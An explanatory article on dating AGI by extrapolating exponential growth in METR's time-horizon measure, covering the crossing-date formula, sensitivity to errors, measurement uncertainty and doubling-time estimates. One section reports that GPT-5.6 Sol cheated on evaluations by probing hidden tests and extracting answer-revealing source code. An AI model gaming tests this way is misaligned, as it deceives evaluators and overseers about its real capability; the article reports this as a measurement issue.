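# Dating AGI by extrapolating exponential growth to a fixed capability threshold

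## How an exponential trend yields a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers disagree about whether it must match a typical worker or the best expert, and whether it must succeed usually or almost always. These differences can move a forecast by years. Forecasters can ask experts when AGI will arrive, or they can extrapolate from a trend. To extrapolate, they choose a numerical measure of AI capability, assume it will keep growing at a constant percentage rate, decide what value would count as AGI, and calculate when the curve reaches that value.

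A capability measure assigns each AI system a number, with better systems getting higher numbers. Extrapolating exponential growth requires a measure with room to keep doubling. Test scores are the most familiar measures, but most are unsuitable because they have a maximum, such as 100%.

Many recent extrapolations use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, 50% by default. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

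### From a growth rate to a date

Write C(t) for capability at date t. The whole method rests on one assumption, that capability grows in proportion to its present level:

dC/dt = rC

The constant r is the growth rate. Dividing both sides by C turns the left side into the derivative of ln C, so the logarithm of capability rises by r every year, whatever level it has reached. Let t0 be the date of the starting measurement and C0 the capability measured then, the baseline. Integrating from t0 gives

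ln C(t) = ln C0 + r(t − t0), or C(t) = C0 · exp(r(t − t0))

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis this is a straight line with slope r. Now fix a threshold C*, the capability that will stand for AGI, and set C(t) equal to it. Solving for t gives the crossing date:

crossing date = t0 + ln(C*/C0) / r

Most people find doubling times easier to think about than growth rates. Capability doubles when exp(rT) = 2, so the doubling time T equals ln 2 / r, and the formula becomes

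crossing date = t0 + T × log2(C*/C0)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of threshold to baseline is the number of doublings between them. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time from baseline to threshold.

The crossing lies in the future only if C* is larger than C0. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, states the same condition in an economic model of AI replacing labour. In the model, capability grows as A0 · exp(gt), and the share of tasks that AI could technically perform rises with capability toward 100%. Song picks a share that counts as near-complete, such as 99%, works out the capability it requires, and calculates the date by dividing the logarithm of that capability's ratio to A0 by g. Because of the curve Song chose for the share, moving the target from 99% to 99.9% raises the required capability by only half, which delays the date by about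 0.6 of a doubling time.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the crossing time as the first moment when capability is at or above the threshold. This definition works for curves of any shape, including those that speed up or stall. Exponential growth never reverses, so an exponential curve crosses each level exactly once.

### Two meanings of "first-order"

The curve above is a first-order exponential, a phrase with two meanings. In one, the curve is first-order because its differential equation, dC/dt = rC, contains the first derivative of C and no higher one. This does little to justify the forecast, because very different curves also solve first-order equations. The equation dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K) yields the logistic curve, which looks exponential early on and then levels off at a ceiling K. The equation dC/dt = kC² yields hyperbolic growth, which reaches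 infinity at a finite date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses hyperbolic growth as a possible result of AI systems improving their own successors, since the proportional growth rate would then rise with C. The exponential differs from both curves because its proportional growth rate is the same at every level of C and at every date.

"First-order" can also describe an approximation. Whatever path capability really follows, if the path is smooth one can expand its logarithm around the starting date:

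ln C(t) = ln C0 + r(t − t0) + ½ r′(t − t0)² + …

Here r is the growth rate at t0 and r′ is the rate at which r is changing. Stopping after the term in r leaves the exponential. This is a better defence of the method, because almost any smooth trend looks exponential for a while. The defence weakens over longer periods because the discarded r′ term grows with the square of the elapsed time. An approximation that works well for the next six months may therefore be poor over the years between the baseline and the threshold.

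### METR's worked example

Kwa and colleagues run the calculation in an appendix, which they call a naive extrapolation. They start from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and set the threshold at one month of full-time human work, or 167 hours. They use a doubling time of 218 days, so the horizon multiplies by about 3.2 each year.

In minutes, 167 hours is 10,020, which is about 257 times 39. Growth by that factor takes almost exactly eight doublings, since 2^8 is 256. Eight doublings of 218 days take 1,744 days, or 4.8 years. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the crossing date falls in September 2029, close to the central estimate of mid-2029 that Kwa and colleagues draw from their full data.

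The inputs in this example are now old. The line from o1 does not reach a horizon of 16 hours until September 2027, but *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 analysis of AI coding agents, already leaves any model with a horizon above 16 hours out of its fit. That analysis extends the same kind of line to a working day, week, month and year. The o1 example is still the clearest illustration of how the formula behaves, and the formula behaves the same way with newer inputs.

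### How errors move the date

Baseline and threshold enter the formula only as a ratio. Halving the baseline therefore has the same effect as doubling the threshold. If either is off by a factor k, the date shifts by

T × log2 k

This is a level error, and it shifts the date by the same amount however far away the threshold is. An error in the growth rate changes the doubling time, and since the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, the whole wait changes by the same factor. The table shows both rules applied to the o1 example.

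| Change to the o1 example | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|
| True horizon is half the measured one | 0.6 years later |
| True horizon is a tenth of the measured one | 2.0 years later |
| Threshold is a working year (2,000 hours) instead of a month | 2.1 years later |
| Doubling time is 207 days instead of 218 | 0.2 years earlier |
| Doubling time is twice as long | 4.8 years later |
| Doubling time is half as long | 2.4 years earlier |

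Kwa and colleagues give the figures of 0.6 and 4.8 years to show that long-range forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on constant factors. The second figure is 8 times the first because the example has eight doublings. In general, with n doublings to go, doubling the doubling time delays the forecast date n times as much as halving the baseline. At eight doublings, misjudging the doubling time by 27 days shifts the date as much as misjudging the baseline by a factor of two.

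Requiring higher reliability is an example of a level shift. METR's headline figures use a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates the delay from requiring 80% instead. If the doubling time is seven months, systems will succeed 80% of the time on today's 50% tasks in 14 months, or two doublings. In the current version of METR's paper, the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings. The delay is constant only because the two horizons grow at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days. If the 80% horizon grew more slowly, the delay would increase every year and the level shift would become a rate error.

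Growth at five times a given rate makes exactly as much progress as growth at the original rate for five times as long. For o1, growth at five times METR's rate would cut the wait from 4.8 years to just under one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same trade between rate and time to the safety policies of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which both set a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is progress at an average of twice the 2018–2024 rate for a year. If "several months" means three and the two reference rates are equal, both thresholds amount to 12 months' worth of progress beyond the trend, gained at four extra months' worth per month under OpenAI's and one under Anthropic's.

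These figures all assume a constant growth rate. If the rate changes, the term in r′ matters. In the o1 example, the starting rate is about 1.7 doublings a year. If that rate rose each year by a tenth of its starting value, the eight doublings would take 4.0 years. If it fell by the same amount each year, they would take 7.9 years. If it fell each year by 11% of its starting value, growth would stop after about nine years and 7.6 doublings, so the trend would never reach the threshold. A modest change in the rate, hard to see in a few years of data, can therefore matter more than a tenfold error in estimating current capability, and a slowdown delays the crossing date more than an equal speed-up advances it.

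### Why forecasters use it

The method needs a baseline, a threshold and a growth rate, and a critic can dispute each number separately. Two people who get different dates can quickly find out which numbers they disagree about, which is harder when both are reporting a hunch. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also puts very different kinds of task in one unit that a layperson understands.

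Forecasters can also test the line against new models long before it reaches the threshold. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about four months after o1. A line drawn from o1 with a doubling time of 218 days gives a time horizon of 59 minutes at o3's release, but METR measured about 110 minutes. Restarting the line from o3 brings the crossing date forward by roughly six months. One early miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction would be evidence that the assumed rate is wrong. Kwa and colleagues also find o3 above their long-run trend, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that forecasters can compare several trends, such as computing power, test scores and time horizons, and become more confident when these agree and less confident when they diverge.

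Tasks that take people the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so if METR's task set happens to be easy for AI, it inflates every model's horizon together. This shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. The date depends mostly on the slope, but their confidence covers only the slope measured so far.

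### What the formula takes for granted

Constant percentage growth makes sense only on a scale where ratios are meaningful. Hours are such a scale, since four hours is twice as long as two. But a four-hour horizon need not represent twice the capability of a two-hour one. If every horizon were squared, the growth rate and the logarithm of C*/C0 would both double, so the date would not change. A scale that is stretched in some places and squeezed in others would be a problem, because steady progress would then show up as a changing growth rate.

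Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found unevenness of this sort in METR's measure. They recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in that logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The o1 example starts at 39 minutes, just past the flat stretch, so its eight doublings may be fairly even in difficulty, if the pattern holds for tasks longer than anyone has tested. But the doubling time comes from a trend that ran through the flat stretch, where doublings may have been easier. Burtsev avoids hours and measures capability by the average logarithm of the fall in the cost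 of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Equal steps on that scale are equal cost ratios by definition, but the data are much harder to collect.

The formula also assumes a constant growth rate up to the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies this assumption as the main limitation of trend extrapolation, which cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and forecasts a plateau, while Kwa and colleagues, who use the same data, think automated AI research would probably shorten the doubling time.

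Kwa and colleagues point out that if AGI can complete every task that human experts can, with at least a 50% success rate, then its 50% time horizon is infinite, because no task is too long for it. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the formula, read literally, gives no date for AGI. A trend that did end in AGI would have to become faster than exponential first. To get a date, a forecaster has to choose a finite horizon, such as a month or a year, as a stand-in and argue that a system that reaches it is close enough to AGI.

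Finally, the measure has to track AGI. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each task, and none involves working with or against other agents. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe their forecast as one about software tasks, not AGI. They add that a system with a one-month software horizon may be capable in many other areas too, since different areas of AI performance have tended to improve together. That is a reasonable guess, but it has to be defended separately, because the formula would still give September 2029 if those areas stopped improving together.

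## Measuring where AI capability stands now

METR's time horizon estimates for the best current AI systems are so imprecise that the choice of starting value can move the projected date of reaching the AGI threshold by a year or more.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

To time its tasks, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically tried each task in the current suite. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

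The contractors start each task with no prior context, like a new hire. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert needs.

METR then gives the AI system the same tasks, along with software that lets it use tools and work in steps. The system tries each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

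p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each system. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and a β of about 0.6. It has about a 50% chance of succeeding at a 12-hour task. Doubling the task length to 24 hours divides the odds of success by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, which lowers the chance to 40%. On a one-hour task, the chance is just over 80%.

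A system that succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks tends to pass some of them consistently and fail others consistently. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the pairings of system and task would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Running a system again on the same task therefore adds little information, and a more precise baseline requires more tasks.

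### Why 50% and 80% give different baselines

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Opus 4.6 that is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Starting from 70 minutes instead of 12 hours adds 3.4 doublings, which delays reaching the same threshold by more than a year if horizons double every four months. Either baseline is legitimate if the threshold uses the same success level, so a forecast of when AI will finish month-long tasks 80% of the time must start from the 80% horizon.

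The gap between the two horizons varies from system to system. METR originally put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Thomas Kwa warns in a January 2026 note for METR that the two horizons are not independent measurements, so these figures don't show that the model improved only on long tasks. Both horizons come from one curve with only two fitted numbers, so the top and bottom of the curve cannot move separately. If a system gets better at very hard tasks, the curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the system has not got worse at anything.

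Failures on very short tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry took the Opus 4.6 results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has few long tasks to correct the fit.

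Barry also tried giving all systems the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a slope to each system. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the improvement on nearly all of their measures. With a common slope, every system's 50% horizon is the same multiple of its 80% horizon, a little over five in Barry's fit. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore lowers the trend in horizons without changing its growth rate.

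Nobody has a usable baseline for much higher reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks capped every system's success rate at 98%, every measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### How uncertain the estimate is

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR produces these intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals reflect chance in which tasks are in the suite, which Barry considers the largest source of error. They do not cover the choice of statistical method, so Barry tested several. The table converts the results into shifts in the crossing date, assuming a fixed threshold and a four-month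 doubling time.

| Treatment of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 11 h 59 min | none |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 5 h | 5.0 months later |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 66 h | 9.8 months earlier |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | 1.7 months later |
| Same slope for every system | about 8.4 h | 2.1 months later |
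| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months later |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months later |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months later |

A few tasks can change the measured horizon a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5. On one, which involved training a small chat model, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems, which is what the RE-Bench tasks are.

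The noise correction adjusts for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably the ones whose lengths METR overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He puts little weight on the exact answer, since the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

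Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a regularisation term that penalised steep slopes more than METR intended. This made every curve too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, so growth looked slightly faster than it was. Removing the term cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, equivalent to about 1.3 months of growth at a four-month doubling time.

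Most of Barry's changes lower the baseline, but other reasonable changes raise it. METR ignores people's failed attempts because contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted those failures as evidence that the tasks were longer, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. It also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of growth at the same doubling time. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

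All these figures are for METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, on research work inside the company, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours on this work.

### When a system outgrows the tasks

To estimate a system's 50% point, METR needs some tasks the system usually passes and some it usually fails. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit on its estimate. METR had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but by February it was calling the enlarged suite nearly saturated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that none of the suite's tasks takes longer than 30 hours and only five take 16 hours or more.

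Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, was too capable for the suite to measure reliably. METR gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If the growth rate is right, extrapolating from this lower bound gives the latest date at which the trend would reach the threshold, but not the earliest.

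GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, but it removes all the data on several long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

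270 hours is about 4.6 doublings more than 11.3 hours. The choice of scoring rule alone therefore moves the crossing date by about 18 months if the doubling time is four months, or by 2.7 years if it is 218 days, as in the o1 example.

There is no obviously correct rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures understates its ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes overstates it if the model cheated because it was stuck. Dropping them is fair only if cheating is unrelated to how hard the model finds the task, which seems unlikely. METR does not treat any of the three resulting numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible for judging whether a model is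 dangerous, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose a baseline, because using the trend to decide where a model stands and then extending the trend from there adds no new information from the model.

METR has since turned to other tests. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments. Five tasks can help show whether a model would speed up AI research, but they are too few to plot how success varies with task length. In November METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*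 (2026).

Adding longer tasks should make horizon estimates for the strongest systems more reliable, because those systems will fail some of them. It also changes what the horizon measures. An hour of open-ended research may be harder for AI than an hour of well-specified programming, so a baseline from the new tasks may not be comparable with a trend fitted to the old ones. A forecaster should take the baseline and the growth rate from the same set of tasks.

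### Whether every doubling is the same size

Even a perfectly measured horizon would still have an uneven scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has this problem. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling require a scale on which a rise of one unit always means the same improvement, just as a rise of one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Test scores can usually show that one system is better than another, but not how much better.

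This is a strong objection to calling a system "twice as capable", but a forecast needs only a scale on which past progress has followed a straight line and some reason to think the line will stay straight up to the threshold. The difficulty is that two scales can agree closely over the measured range and diverge beyond it.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It estimates a difficulty for each task, an ability for each AI system, and a curve that converts the time a task takes humans into difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability in that range produces a large jump in the horizon.

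Correcting for the flat stretch matters most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction barely changes today's baseline, but it does change the older points that forecasters use to calculate the growth rate.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. It is not an assumption of the estimates, which are fitted without release dates. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, happen to match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact fit. Exponential growth in horizons, measured in hours, therefore corresponds closely to steady growth in ability.

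They stop being equivalent once the conversion from hours to difficulty changes, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as shorter ones. In the o1 example the threshold is 167 hours, but the longest task in the suite they studied takes about 30, so nobody has measured the conversion over the last two and a half of the eight doublings. At 218 days each, those doublings take about 18 months. With the same steady gain in ability, they would take nine months if each added half as much difficulty as earlier doublings, or three years if each added twice as much.

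### A scale that needs no logarithm

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also uses item-response theory, but it combines results from many benchmarks into one score per system instead of measuring capability in hours. The score means little by itself because it is not tied to anything outside the tests, such as human time, but Nguyen and Fithian note that this lets Epoch combine so many benchmarks.

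The index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, so a crossing date needs only subtraction and division:

crossing date = t0 + (I* − I0) / s

I0 is the present score, I* is the threshold score and s is the number of points gained each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best system scores 160, the index rises by 15 points a year and the threshold is 310. The gap of 150 points would take ten years to close.

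Putting the same scores into the exponential formula would be a mistake, because the zero point of the index is arbitrary. Growth from 160 to 175 in the first year is 9.4%, and at that rate the index would reach 310 in 7.4 years. If Epoch added 100 to every score, the systems would be no different, but the exponential formula would give 8.1 years. The calculation based on subtracting scores gives ten years in both cases.

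If I is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, then s is one doubling per doubling time, and the subtraction formula becomes the time-horizon formula. Both formulas assume steady progress on some scale, but a threshold is easier to defend when it is a time horizon. People know what a month's work is, so they can argue about whether a system that does a month's work on its own is close to AGI. It is much harder to justify setting the AGI threshold at 310 points rather than 250.

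Yearly gains may no longer be constant at Anthropic. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data in 2026 and estimated that it was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The index was part of the evidence, and thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

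METR's data included three unreleased models, all better than any then public. A forecaster who knows only the released models therefore underestimates current capability. If the best internal model is six months ahead of the public trend, AI as a whole will cross the threshold six months earlier than the public data suggest, even if the forecaster has the growth rate exactly right.

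## Estimating the growth rate from past data

METR's data support doubling times from 89 to 207 days, depending mainly on which years the estimate includes. At those rates, the eight doublings from o1's horizon to a month of work would take between 1.9 and 4.5 years.

### Fitting the line

Kwa and colleagues get their doubling time from a linear regression. They plot the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the date its developer announced it, and find the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible:

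ln h = a + b·d

Here h is the horizon and d is the release date. The slope b is the growth rate r in the crossing-date formula, so the doubling time is ln 2 / b. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the slope is about 1.22 per year, which gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The horizon therefore grows by a factor of exp(1.22), or 3.4, each year.

Two models are enough for a rough check. GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes differ by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. OpenAI released the models about 6.2 years apart, so each doubling took 193 days on average. The regression gives a slower rate because it also uses the models in between, and o3 lies above the line.

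The regression leaves out models that were well behind the best when they came out. Developers also release small, cheap models, which would lower the line even if the best models kept improving at the same pace. But a model is more likely to set a record if METR has overestimated its horizon. Estimates for recent models are the least precise, so selecting record-holders may make the trend look slightly steeper than it is. Some record-holders may also be missing, since METR does not test every release. Its tracker lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon estimate.

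### Why the starting year matters

METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting years, shown here with the original estimate.

| Data | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4 times | 4.5 years |
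| Full series, January 2026 | 196 days | not given | 3.6 times | 4.3 years |
| Since 2023, January 2026 | 131 days | 107–161 | 7 times | 2.9 years |
| Since 2024, January 2026 | 89 days | not given | 17 times | 1.9 years |

All four estimates predate METR's correction of March 2026, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At the 89-day rate there were about seven doublings between early 2024 and late 2025, so the correction should lengthen that doubling time by only about 5%. *The Task Horizon*, Poleg's online chart with data up to April 2026, gives later doubling times from METR's results file, 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. These reflect newer models as well as the correction, so they don't isolate the correction's effect, but both are close to the January estimates. The chart gives no figure for growth since 2024.

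The long-run estimate is slower because progress was slower in the early years. Between GPT-2 and the first version of GPT-4, in March 2023, the horizon doubled about every 222 days. Between that version and Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it doubled about every 151 days. Progress within the later period was uneven too. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, barely longer than the March version's 3.5 minutes. Starting from the November version instead gives a doubling time of 116 days, because it leaves out the months when the horizon hardly grew.

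Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible acceleration in 2024 but had little confidence in it. The first version of their paper had only six leading models from 2024 and 2025, and the current version has seven. Few models over a short period give an imprecise slope. If n models are spread evenly over L years, with a typical scatter of σ around the line, the standard error of the slope is about

σ√(12/n) / L

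Using half as many models over a third of the time therefore makes the error about four times as large.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the January 2026 update as confirmation of the faster trend, but the update is only partly independent evidence, because the new suite keeps most of the old tasks and METR re-estimated models that were already in the old trend. The doubling time since 2024 had already fallen to 109 days on the old tasks, and changing the tasks reduced it to 89 days. METR's estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old tasks and 89 times on the new ones, which shortened the implied doubling time between the two models from 147 days to 116.

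METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall. The change also affects whether the acceleration looks real. On the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which included the full-series figure of 196. On the new tasks, it is 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196. The full-series figure combines old and new results, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models.

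Some of the speed-up may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where doublings are easy. The best models crossed almost all of it between late 2023 and the end of 2024, going from under 4 minutes to 39. But growth stayed fast afterwards, so the flat stretch can't explain all of the speed-up. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling time of 113 days. Even if the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by a full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time would be 130 days.

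### Choosing between a long average and a recent rate

A growth rate averaged over a long period is precise, but if the rate changed during that period, the average matches neither the old rate nor the current one. A rate estimated only from recent data is more relevant but noisier, and a forecaster who picks the starting date after seeing the data can easily mistake a chance run of fast growth for a new trend.

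The choice greatly affects long-range forecasts. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, use the seven-month doubling time and calculate that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The same calculation gives about 110,000 times with a doubling time of 131 days, and about 28 million times with 89 days.

The estimate from data since 2023, about 130 days, is the best single choice. It covers both the flat spell of 2023 and the surge that followed, and it barely changed when METR corrected its error and added newer models. The 89-day estimate has neither advantage. The full-series estimate is slower largely because of three early models, which METR measured mostly on tasks lasting seconds. A forecaster who expects the recent surge to fade could still reasonably prefer the full-series estimate. *METR time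 horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as one recent source of gains runs into limits on computing power.

### Growth on other measures

The acceleration does not seem to be peculiar to METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects such as Django, and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

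The 70-day doubling time is probably too short. The people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench Verified assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors, who started without that knowledge, took much longer than the estimates on the easiest tasks. The estimates therefore make weak models' horizons too short, which exaggerates later growth. Suppose a weak model's horizon is 5 minutes by the estimates but 20 minutes by contractors' times, while the estimate for a stronger model released a year later is correct. The error adds two doublings to that year's growth, so if the true doubling time were 143 days, the measured one would be 80 days.

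The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time: 8 months, made in November 2025, and 4.7 months, made in February 2026. Eight doublings would take 5.3 years at the first rate and 3.1 years at the second. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the February estimate is for 80% reliability and covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

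In another security study, the estimated growth rate also depends on the window. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that time horizons doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019, but every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. METR's doubling times for the same periods are shorter, at about 6.5 and 2.9 months.

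*WeirdML time horizons* finds a doubling time of about five months on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, using a language model's guesses at how long people would need to solve them. It calls this fairly consistent with METR's seven months. But the WeirdML data start in June 2023, so METR's doubling time since 2023, about 4.3 months, is a better comparison and a closer match.

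Growth may have sped up again since late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in METR's study of Anthropic, the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If time horizons sped up by the same factor, an 89-day doubling time would fall to 47 days, but this extrapolates boldly from one company's scores on easily checked tasks. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest period look exceptional when it is not.

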